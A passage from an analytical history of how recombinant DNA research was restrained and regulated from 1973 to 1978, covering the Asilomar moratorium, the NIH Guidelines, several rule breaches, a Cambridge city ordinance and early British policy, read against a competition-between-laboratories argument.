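Berg's decision bound nobody else, and the work soon became much easier. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, cut DNA with an enzyme that left ends that stuck together readily, joined the fragments to a plasmid and put the result into bacteria. They published the method in November 1973, as Cohen (2013) recalls in *DNA cloning*. Berg later said that a high school class could have done such an experiment with materials anyone could buy.

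Boyer described the method in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small scientific meeting. Attendees discussed the hazards that evening, and the next morning they voted overwhelmingly to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to set up a study group. A smaller majority voted to make the letter public. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote it, and the journal *Science* published it that September.

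Krimsky has a less flattering explanation for the timing. He says top scientists became uneasy because they lost their near monopoly on the technique when it reached people without exceptional skill. This motive is hard to separate from concern about safety, since less skilled researchers may have been more dangerous, and many biochemists had never learned to handle microbes safely.

The Academy passed the problem to a committee under Berg. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other laboratories were by then requesting plasmids, some for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg said he was "really shocked". One laboratory had held back and others were preparing to do the work anyway, which is a small example of step 2 of the competition objection. Berg's committee responded by asking everyone to stop at once.

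### What the 1974 letter asked for

The committee met at MIT in April 1974, and its letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was the making of new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, if those strains did not already have it. It also included plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature.
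- Type 2 was the joining of DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

In its letter, the committee advised researchers to weigh carefully any plans to join animal DNA to plasmids or to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Its reason was that the DNA of many animal cells contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. The committee did not ask anyone to defer these experiments, although Grace's case study counts them as one of three delayed types.

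This distinction mattered to the competition between laboratories. The letter cites unpublished results from three of its eleven signatories, David Hogness, Ronald Davis and Boyer, on joining fruit-fly DNA to plasmids and phages, and that work could continue. Richard Roblin, another signatory, defended the distinction by arguing that people had some idea how a tumour virus might behave in a bacterium but could only guess about unknown animal DNA. Grace also reports a more tactical reason, that a short list was more likely to be accepted. The signatories did make some sacrifices. Cohen and Boyer had been building plasmids with antibiotic resistance, the subject of Type 1, and Berg's abandoned experiment belonged to Type 2.

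The signatories asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to oversee experiments to evaluate the hazards, develop procedures to limit the spread of recombinant molecules, and write guidelines for researchers. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who agreed to stop knew roughly when the question would come up again. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

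Robert Stone, then the NIH director, promised prompt action on the day Berg presented the letter to the press. Baltimore had wondered beforehand whether such a small group could bring about a moratorium. Roblin remembered that some people, however, opposed a moratorium on principle because they considered free inquiry an absolute right. Irving Crawford, another scientist, saw it as an invitation to a "burgeoning bureaucracy".

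Scientists also disagreed about the risks, and nobody had the data to settle the question. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist, recalled that "concentric circles of ignorance" surrounded the whole analysis. Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, wrote to Berg in September 1974 that recombinants arise in nature all the time. He argued that if a new one had any advantage over its competitors, it would already be widespread, so only laboratory workers were at risk. Others thought of new dangers. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss worried that gut bacteria with genes for digesting cellulose would deprive people of the fibre in their diet. Ananda Chakrabarty, who wanted to make such bacteria, replied that they might help to feed people in countries short of food.

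### The meeting at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar ones abroad, and 21 journalists. The scientists came from the United States and twelve other countries, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Attendance was by invitation. The organisers chose people who were doing or considering the research, experts on its hazards, and others whom the session chairs selected. They did not seek official delegates from governments. A few companies sent people, including Eli Lilly, which made insulin and hoped that bacteria could produce it.

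Participants described the atmosphere very differently. Berg remembered a frank scientific discussion that gained the public's trust. Boyer called the meeting "a nightmare", and Cohen said that people who disagreed with the organisers were afraid to say so. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed any regulation. On the other side, Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist and one of the organisers, repeatedly warned that if the scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them and governments would legislate.

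Berg also noticed that people readily saw the risks in other laboratories' experiments but not in their own. Watson said much the same. This makes agreement harder to reach, because each laboratory will want the limits to apply to somebody else's work.

Several lawyers spoke on the last evening. The law professor Roger Dworkin, who had written to Berg asking to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured anyone. One participant recalled the lawyers telling Watson that an accident could close Cold Spring Harbor. Berg said that some of the scientists "blanched", and he believed the session changed the outcome of the conference.

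If Berg is right, the participants were responding partly to a penalty, before anybody had written a binding rule. In the game with two firms, a large enough expected fine makes restraint the best choice even for a firm that sees no danger in racing. But Berg was speaking decades later, and in their report soon after the conference, the organisers gave some of the credit to unscheduled workshops where biologists had worked out how to breed safer bacteria. Both may have helped, since the lawyers gave people a reason to want limits and the workshops made the limits easier to work under.

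#### The vote

The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. One of them later said they had decided against a vote "because we thought we would be voted down". Berg told the final session that the draft was the organisers' own report to the Academy. Brenner asked for a vote anyway, and Berg agreed to a show of hands, beginning with the first paragraph. An observer never saw more than five or six hands raised against any part of the statement.

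Cohen voted no, and remembered only two others joining him, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. He said this was because the organisers wanted authority to write up the "consensus" after everyone had gone home, which is an objection to the procedure as much as to the limits. The organisers did rewrite the statement afterwards to take account of the ballots and letters from participants. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer thought the final version differed in several significant respects from the one he had voted on. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, said that people had voted yes "in order to meet the deadline and get out". The vote is therefore good evidence that most participants accepted limits in principle, but weaker evidence that they accepted the final wording.

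The organisers left out one section of the draft, saying that the participants had not discussed it and that it applied mainly to American institutions. Instead, they sent the Academy a separate outline of possible ways to monitor compliance. So the published recommendations included detailed safety measures but no system for checking whether anyone followed them.

### Matching containment to risk

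Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the final text as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its central idea is that the containment for an experiment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers described four levels of containment. They admitted that the first estimates of risk would be partly intuitive, so they wanted strict standards at the start, with changes as people learned more.

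| Level | Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | A new organism that is unlikely to be more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | DNA from fruit flies, frogs and other cold-blooded animals |
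| Moderate | A real chance of making something significantly harmful | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals, birds and animal viruses |
| High | Possibly severe harm | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, bacteria that can grow only in the laboratory | Some experiments that make dangerous bacteria resistant to more antibiotics |

Under the Asilomar rules, nobody was to do certain other experiments with the containment then available. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product. These experiments were only deferred, and better containment might allow them later.

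The conference participants agreed that most of the work should proceed under safeguards, although the National Library of Medicine describes the conference as an endorsement of the moratorium. For some experiments, the new recommendations were stricter than the moratorium. The 1974 letter only advised caution with animal DNA. After Asilomar, anyone who wanted to copy unidentified pieces of mammalian DNA was supposed to use weakened bacteria, which biologists were still developing. Experiments with whole tumour viruses, like the one Mertz had planned, had to wait for those bacteria too.

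Graded containment probably suited rivals better than a ban would have. A laboratory could keep competing if it bought the equipment and used the right strain. Participants also agreed that improved strains would be freely available to anyone, so no laboratory would fall behind merely because another had developed a safer strain first.

The weakness of the approach is that it depends on the containment working. Curtiss and others produced disabled *E. coli* that needed nutrients they could not make. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later repeated some of the experiments and found that such bacteria could survive on material from ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open. Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, so the error seems to have done no harm, but biologists could not have known that in 1975.

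### How strong the competition was

The field was competitive. Fredrickson compares its ambitious young researchers to "budding investment bankers" and says they worried more about keeping their edge than about germs. Some of them moved cultures by sucking them into glass tubes, with a plug of cotton to protect their mouths.

Mertz's career is the clearest example of how restraint could set a scientist back. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Yi describes this as the kind of experiment Mertz had been unable to do because of safety concerns. Cohen and Boyer eventually obtained the patents on the basic method, and Mertz moved to England after her doctorate to work on other techniques. She had held back for two years and others had got ahead, as steps 1 and 2 of the objection predict. Her junior position may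 also have counted against her. Peter Lobban, a fellow student at Stanford, had proposed in 1969 to use bacteria with recombinant genes to manufacture human hormones, and he also lost out to Cohen and Boyer.

Participants and archival historians disagree about how early commercial interests became involved. Berg recalled that a few companies took part in discussions at Asilomar, but described commercial interest mostly as arriving later and then helping to defeat proposals for a ban. Yi shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg and Morrow already knew about the effort. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The archival evidence seems stronger because the filing is dated. It doesn't show that anyone broke the moratorium, since a university could seek a patent on completed work without performing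 any of the deferred experiments.

Dozens of laboratories could probably do recombinant DNA work, and many of their leaders knew one another, but this is a guess because a firm count is hard to find. In their 1974 letter, Berg and his co-signatories wrote only of "several groups" with plans. Fredrickson mentions half a dozen productive British centres in molecular biology, others in Paris and elsewhere in Europe, and by far the largest number in the United States. These centres were not necessarily all equipped to join DNA, but the new method was so easy that the number of capable laboratories was probably rising month by month. Asilomar had 134 participants who were not journalists, though some of them came as experts on hazards or law.

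#### What a delay cost

The formal moratorium lasted about seven months, from the letter to the conference, and covered only two types of experiment. Researchers could keep publishing on everything else. Watson remembered a longer and more painful interruption of "a couple of year[s]", during which he thought about regulations instead of science. That roughly matches the 23 months between the letter and the NIH guidelines of June 1976, which gave researchers detailed rules. The journalist Victor McElheny recalled scientists at Asilomar who feared that regulation would stifle careers that had just taken off.

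None of this measures the harm done by a month's delay. Most laboratories probably lost little as long as everyone waited, because scientific credit depends on being first and a pause that applies to everyone need not change who gets there first. The loss would fall mainly on whoever had been closest to a result, and on patients if a treatment came later. Hogness argued in 1977 that needless regulation would delay the production of insulin, for which demand already exceeded supply.

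#### Whether anyone cheated

Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had observed it universally, despite "widespread consternation", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 "Affair"* (Falkow, 2012) says that scientists both called for the moratorium and observed it. These accounts are not fully independent, and Berg and Singer had an interest in the reputation of the conference because they organised it. No inspector visited any laboratory to check compliance.

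A better reason to believe them is that a biologist who did a forbidden experiment to beat a rival would have had to publish it to get the credit, and publication would have revealed the breach. The NIH relied on other scientists to review proposals, so experts who had themselves agreed to wait would then have judged that person's next grant application. Competition for priority therefore made cheating less attractive than it first appears. Someone who wanted a secret product or weapon would not have faced the same problem, and the Soviet Union did later use recombinant DNA in its weapons research. Yi also mentions a breach of the later rules in San Francisco, during the commercial race to produce insulin.

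The biologists' payoffs were probably closer to those of an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. Most of them seem to have been willing to wait if others did, and they had little to gain from a breach that everyone would notice. The requests for plasmids in 1973 and 1974 suggest that some would have gone ahead without a common agreement. But none of them stood to gain a decisive advantage by cheating, so we can infer little from their restraint about what they would have done with such an advantage at stake.

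### What the organisers left off the agenda

At the opening session Baltimore announced that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the use of the new techniques in weapons. Krimsky criticises this, saying that the participants assessed the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial and other possible misuse. He also objects to the guest list, which included few experts in health and nobody to represent environmental interests. He suggests that the organisers could have invited nominations from professional associations, but that they feared losing control of the issues.

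Yi names several other scholars, including Benjamin Hurlbut, who find the approach too technocratic because it left out wider ethical and social questions. Susan Wright, a historian of science, and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how science and government interact, have also criticized the scientists for defining the problem too narrowly. These critics all object that a small group of people with a stake in the research decided which of its dangers counted, and that this protected their freedom to continue.

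Berg and Singer wrote that the organisers had deliberately chosen a narrow agenda, partly because they lacked time and partly because the medical and social applications were still speculative. Baltimore said that scientists felt unqualified to answer moral questions on behalf of everyone else. He and Berg believed that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and that a similar meeting on stem cells would fail because people disagree about stem cells for religious and moral reasons. Berg also said that having journalists in the room protected the meeting from accusations of secrecy.

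This reply is fairly convincing for human genetic engineering, which was a long way off in 1975, but less so for weapons. By Berg's own account, people at the time often suspected that the Soviet Union was doing weapons research and that the United States might be too, so the danger was not remote. His explanation is that the scientists had no control over it. One of the conference's working groups nevertheless urged governments to prohibit military uses by treaty. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the existing treaty on biological weapons already prohibited them.

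The two sides disagree less about motive than they seem to. Berg acknowledged that the threat of outside regulation had encouraged the participants to produce their own recommendations, and Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Boyer, who had no reason to side with the critics, found the attempt at self-regulation self-serving. The scientists could sincerely fear both an accident and a clumsy law, and their wish to keep government out doesn't make the safety measures worthless. But that wish gave rivals a reason besides safety to accept limits, because a laboratory that refused to cooperate might have brought stricter rules on itself and the others.

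## How the recommendations became binding

A biologist who broke the moratorium in 1974 risked little beyond the disapproval of colleagues. By the end of 1976, a biologist who broke the rules could lose a federal grant, and from February 1977 anyone doing recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also had to obey a city ordinance.

People often use "Asilomar" to refer to four different things: norms, guidelines, funding conditions and laws. A norm is a shared expectation that people uphold through approval and blame. A guideline is written advice that anyone may ignore. A funding condition applies only to those who accept the money, while a law applies to everyone in its territory. Funding conditions and laws are binding because breaking them carries a penalty.

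The moratorium was a norm and the Asilomar statement was a guideline, but the statement became binding on scientists with federal grants after about a day. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, reports that NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met as soon as the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The committee proposed detailed rules that December. Fredrickson, the NIH director, took comments at a public meeting in February 1976 and announced the final version on 23 June. He called the rules "guidelines", a name kept in later editions such as NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), but scientists with NIH grants had to follow them.

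### Levels, prohibitions and committees

The NIH Guidelines combined physical barriers with weakened organisms, as the Asilomar statement had proposed. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Maxine Singer, 1977) describes four levels of physical containment and, for work with *E. coli*, three levels of biological containment.

| Level | Main requirement |
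|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital's microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | P1, plus safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | P2, plus air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, inside further barriers |
| EK1 | A harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with plasmids or viruses that are unlikely to spread |
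| EK2 | A strain, plasmid or virus altered so that the new DNA rarely survives outside the laboratory, as laboratory tests must show |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals |

Suppose a biologist wanted to copy the rat gene for insulin. If she started with a mixture of rat DNA fragments, which might include unknown harmful genes, she needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 system. If she first purified the gene to 99% and had evidence that nothing harmful came with it, she could drop one level on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she had bacteria that carried only the gene she wanted and had shown that it was harmless, she could continue at P2 and EK1. Human DNA usually required P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had an EK3 system in January 1977, so only the few places with P4 laboratories could do that work.

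The strictest requirements therefore applied to isolating the gene, the first step and the one laboratories were racing to complete. Laboratories also could not use an EK2 system until the NIH director had certified it. By January 1977 he had certified one strain of *E. coli*, for use with either of two plasmids, and one virus.

NIH kept the Asilomar statement's temporary prohibitions on dangerous disease organisms, toxin genes and large cultures that could make a harmful product. The advisory committee could, however, allow larger cultures for work of direct benefit to society. NIH also prohibited experiments that might make a plant disease more severe, let it attack new species, or give microbes a new resistance to a useful drug. Scientists could not release any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment.

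The scientist in charge of a project had to assess its hazards, train the staff and report accidents. Each institution had to set up a committee, later called a biosafety committee, to check its laboratories. When the scientist applied for a grant, the NIH's ordinary scientific reviewers also checked the proposed containment. The advisory committee handled disputes and advised the director on which systems to certify. It originally consisted of 14 scientists, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, by the NIH official Bernard Talbot. The committee added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. In 1978, NIH enlarged it to 25 members and required every biosafety committee to include at least two outsiders.

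Scientists who ignored the rules could lose their grants. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this threat made researchers likely to comply, because most of the field's funding was federal. Institutions had the same incentive. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA for Love of Money* (1976) reports that federal grants supplied more than half of Harvard Medical School's budget, and that the school set up its committee to keep them. The school had prepared to fight Congress over a law tying federal aid to student admissions, but it quietly accepted the recombinant DNA rules.

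According to the National Library of Medicine, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it would regulate research that it also paid for. The first serious breach gave his objection some support.

### The insulin gene in San Francisco

In early 1977 groups at the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard and the City of Hope hospital were competing to copy the insulin gene. The San Francisco group wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that was easier to work with than the older ones. In January the advisory committee approved it provisionally, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval through two telephone calls and began the experiment. He later said that he had not known that approval and certification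 were different.

His group learned of the mistake at a meeting on 4 February. They made no new clones after that, but they kept growing and examining the existing ones until at least 3 March, by which time they had confirmed that they had the gene. In mid-March William Rutter, the department head, telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science and chair of the advisory committee. Rutter later testified that they agreed to have the clones destroyed and decided against a formal disclosure. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the work with a less effective plasmid, which NIH certified in April, and the laboratory directors announced the result in May without mentioning the breach.

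None of them told the university's biosafety committee, whose chairman heard rumours through a laboratory technician. The public found out on 30 September from Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*. By then, according to the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), people in the field were asking how the group had finished so quickly under the rules when a Harvard group was taking much longer. Rivals can help detect cheating because they know how long the work should take and have a reason to complain.

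The Senate held a hearing, and the university and NIH investigated, but they took no further action against anyone. Ullrich had lost some weeks of work. A potentially larger consequence came in 1995, in a patent lawsuit between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. The judge found that the group had kept DNA from the first experiment and used data from it in their paper and patent application, while naming the certified plasmid in both. Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman testified that they had destroyed the DNA, but the judge did not believe them and held the patent unenforceable. The university was still appealing when Cook-Deegan wrote.

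The original mistake may well have been innocent. Cook-Deegan blames it partly on the speed of the competition, which led people to pass on NIH decisions by telephone, and partly on an understaffed NIH office. The work after 4 February is harder to excuse, and the university's own committee found no satisfactory explanation for it. The obvious explanation is competition. The judge quoted Goodman's notes of a call to the biotechnology company Genentech that March: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The rule seems to have had some force even without a punishment, because the group could not openly use a result obtained by breaking it.

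The experiment itself seems to have added no danger. Tests later showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmids NIH had already certified.

### Thomas and Cline

NIH was harsher with Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who turned out to have broken no safety rule. Thomas had sat on the committee that proposed the Guidelines, and he told Takeshita in *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules* that they were "excessively cautious". A graduate student in his laboratory alleged that he was doing P3 experiments in a P2 laboratory. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group, then asked NIH for information about his work, and NIH found it had no signed agreement from him to follow the Guidelines.

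In December 1977 NIH barred Thomas from spending his grant on recombinant DNA research because a form had arrived late, though he could still use the money for other research. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* (Dahl, 1977) reported that he had given the form to Harvard on 2 November, but it reached NIH on 9 December, more than three weeks after the deadline. The grant was worth $112,000 (Hays, *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist*). NIH lifted the restriction the following June, after it found no evidence that his laboratory practices broke the rules.

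NIH suspended Thomas's funds over a late form but imposed no penalty for the San Francisco experiment with an uncertified plasmid. Publicity about the San Francisco case may have made officials stricter by the time they dealt with Thomas. His case is also evidence that the rules could constrain a scientist who saw no need for them. Thomas called the dangers imaginary, yet no one investigators interviewed from his laboratory said he had ever ignored the Guidelines.

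Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, faced the most severe consequences. In July 1980 he put cells treated with recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. He treated one in Israel and the other in Italy, after telling both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA. His university's committee on human experiments had been considering a similar proposal from him for 14 months. During that time he had resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. The committee rejected the proposal the day after he finished treating the second patient.

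The Guidelines applied to Cline's work abroad because they covered any experiment with molecules that federal money had helped to make. Rumours spread among blood specialists, and John Fletcher, an NIH bioethicist, telephoned Cline, who denied everything. NIH wrote to his university in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Cline resigned as chairman of his department and lost several grants. For the next three years he had to attach the investigators' report to applications for NIH funding.

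Cook-Deegan considers the punishment fair but thinks breaking the rules protecting patients was much more serious than breaking the recombinant DNA rules. NIH punished both violations together, so we can't tell from the penalties what it would have done about the recombinant DNA violation alone.

### A city makes a law

NIH could impose its rules only where there was federal money. Other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, adopted the same rules for their own grantees, but a company that paid for its own research was free to ignore them.

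A funder also loses its influence over a kind of research if it refuses to fund it. US regulations prohibited federal funding of research on human in vitro fertilisation unless an ethics board had reviewed it, and that board ceased to exist in 1980. The research continued in private centres. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct way of influencing the work, as Cook-Deegan recounts.

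Cambridge addressed the gap by passing a law. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* traces the controversy partly to a newspaper story about Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory. On the evening of 23 June 1976, the day Fredrickson announced the Guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing and said that the debate should not be left to any one group. The city council then called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT, and appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the question.

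The board's members included a nurse, an engineer, a doctor, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and met in public twice a week through the autumn. Scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their research on some evenings, and on others the board held debates between supporters of different safety rules.

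In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, with additions that included a city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The council unanimously passed an ordinance in February. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We’ve Been Here Before*, take this outcome as evidence that the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of what made the research governable. They are right that citizens added inspections and legal force. But the board took most of the technical content from the scientists, so their part looks small in enforcing the rules, though not in writing them.

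Other places, including Princeton, Berkeley and the states of New York and Maryland, also made the Guidelines compulsory. Cambridge became one of the biotechnology industry's main centres, although step 4 of the competition objection implies that companies would avoid places with such rules. An opinion article in Observer (2026) claims that companies came because the rules were clear. Clear rules may have helped, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the companies anyway. It is safer to conclude only that the rules did not drive the industry out. They had added only modestly to what NIH already required of the universities.

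### Congress does not

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy asked President Ford to find ways to make everyone follow the Guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law covering private industry, and Talbot counts 16 bills introduced in Congress that year. More than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees. When scientists met at the National Academy of Sciences in March 1977 to discuss how to govern the research, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned". Most people expected a law of some kind, and the debate was about what it should contain.

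None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Talbot says there was great disagreement about their provisions. Some of the disagreement concerned secrecy. The 1977 *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* warned universities that the government would hold information about all research plans in the field, including those with no federal funding.

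Scientists also lobbied against the bills, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology. Lobbying was still going on in June 1978, when Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reported on the legislative manoeuvring in Washington. Fredrickson wanted to keep the rules flexible and leave much of the review to universities. According to Cook-Deegan, Fredrickson in effect told scientists that anyone who disliked the advisory committee should consider what Congress had in mind.

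It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because any of three other changes could have weakened support for a law without it. By then more biologists believed that an accident was unlikely to cause serious harm, the insulin and growth hormone experiments had drawn attention to the benefits, and NIH had added non-scientists to its committee. Timing may have mattered too, because the San Francisco group's breach happened while Congress was drafting bills but stayed out of the news until September. Cook-Deegan thinks that earlier disclosure might have produced a stricter law, though he allows that a prompt and open admission could have increased confidence in the scientists instead.

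The failure of the bills gives the competition objection little support. Scientists opposed them mainly because they wanted flexible rules and control over their own research. Neither Talbot nor Cook-Deegan lists fear of falling behind other countries among the reasons the bills failed.

### What companies did without a law

Companies remained free to ignore the Guidelines, except where a state or city had made them compulsory. In January 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance, which let a company register its experiments and have NIH check that its biosafety committee met the usual standards. Fifty-one companies had registered their committees by 1983.

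Some companies also asked permission for work they could legally have done without it. The 1978 version of the Guidelines required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments above ten litres, a volume a manufacturer would easily exceed. Companies including Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans for large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and NIH approved them after the advisory committee had reviewed them.

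The companies' motives are less well documented than their actions. NIH offered them advice on the rules, certification of new bacteria and plasmids, and protection for trade secrets. Fredrickson believed that the committee's reviews had helped to prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. Cook-Deegan adds that people in the field understood that a breach could damage public trust and threaten the research. Companies may also have hoped to make a federal law look unnecessary, but most of this happened after the bills of 1977 had failed, so that hope is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

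Talbot gives no total for the industry, so these figures don't show how many companies stayed outside the system. The companies that registered may have been the ones that found it easiest to comply. The absence of known breaches by companies isn't very reassuring either, because private laboratories could avoid the scrutiny that university scientists faced through grant conditions and freedom-of-information requests.

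### Did scientists govern themselves?

One common explanation of why scientists followed the rules is that they governed themselves. Another is that NIH controlled their funding and Congress was threatening to legislate.

The first explanation fits the early period, when scientists kept the moratorium before anyone had power to punish them and then wrote most of the rules that followed. The explanation does not fit how breaches came to light. In San Francisco, the scientists and a senior NIH official kept the breach quiet until a journalist exposed it. A student and a campaigning group started the inquiry into Thomas. Cline's colleagues at least spread the rumours that led NIH to question him, although a newspaper had to establish the facts in public. Biologists were good at writing rules and noticing when others broke them, but much less willing to report a breach officially.

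Grant money better explains what universities did after 1976. Harvard Medical School set up its committee to keep its grants, and Thomas followed rules that he thought pointless. NIH alone could put the same condition on most of the country's competing laboratories, so a laboratory that complied did not fall behind the others. Laws are supposed to prevent a race to the bottom in this way, and NIH achieved much of the same effect without one. But grant money cannot explain the moratorium, or why companies with no grants at stake asked for NIH's approval.

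The threat of legislation is harder to assess. It was real in 1976 and 1977, and it gave scientists a reason to make the NIH system work. But if it had been the main reason for compliance, we would expect more breaches after the bills failed, and Cook-Deegan records only one, Cline's. This is weak evidence, because NIH was also loosening the rules by then, so scientists had less to gain by breaking them.

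The light burden of compliance probably helped under either explanation. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together delayed recombinant DNA research by at most two or three years. Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers who would hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines. He thinks the scientists would have broken the rules more often if NIH had made them more burdensome or less flexible.

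## Competition between countries over recombinant DNA

NIH's grant conditions put most American laboratories under the same rules, but they did little to restrain laboratories abroad. If step 4 of the competition objection is right, we should expect governments in this position to refuse to impose strict rules on their own scientists, or to drop them once another country offers looser ones.

European biologists worried about competition before any rules existed. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reconstructs their discussions from the archives of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists. In July 1974 Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, complained that a "fairly small group of colleagues" had banned experiments of great interest. The next year he passed on someone else's suspicion that the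 Americans were running a "closed shop", in which they would go on exploiting their early results while the moratorium kept everybody else out.

Weissmann's remedy was a laboratory where Europeans could do the risky experiments safely. European governments agreed to build one in Heidelberg, at the new European Molecular Biology Laboratory, for about 5 million Deutschmarks (about $2 million at the time). Britain had offered its defence laboratory at Porton Down, but most other countries did not want to start the research at a military site. So the fear of falling behind led governments to spend money on containment, which the competition objection would not lead us to expect.

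### The British system

The advisory board for Britain's research councils set up a committee under Lord Ashby on 27 July 1974, the day after the call for a moratorium appeared in *Science*. The committee concluded that the work's great benefits justified continuing it under rigorous safeguards, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament. Dixon (1975), in *Tailored genes*, called the media reaction "remarkably restrained" and thought the British were too preoccupied with their economic troubles to worry about science.

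A second committee, under Sir Robert Williams, then wrote a code of practice. Alan Russell's doctoral thesis covering about thirty countries, *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (1984), describes growing impatience among scientists in the meantime. *Nature* reported an admission at a meeting in Oxford in July 1975 that some of them had already begun work. The worldwide moratorium had ended by then, so this was not necessarily a breach, but it suggests that restraint was weakening while British scientists waited for their rules.

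The Williams code came out in the summer of 1976, soon after the NIH Guidelines. It generally required stricter physical containment than the NIH did, but it did not ban any experiment outright.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the containment | The scientist, from a published list, with local and NIH review | The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), case by case |
| Who had to comply | Scientists with federal grants, and others where a state or city required it | Everyone, including companies, had to give notice of experiments from August 1978 |
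| How officials could enforce the rules | NIH could withdraw grants | The Health and Safety Executive could inspect and prosecute |
| Who sat on the central committee | Almost entirely scientists at first, with more outsiders from 1978 | A chairman, eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four members for the public and two for management |

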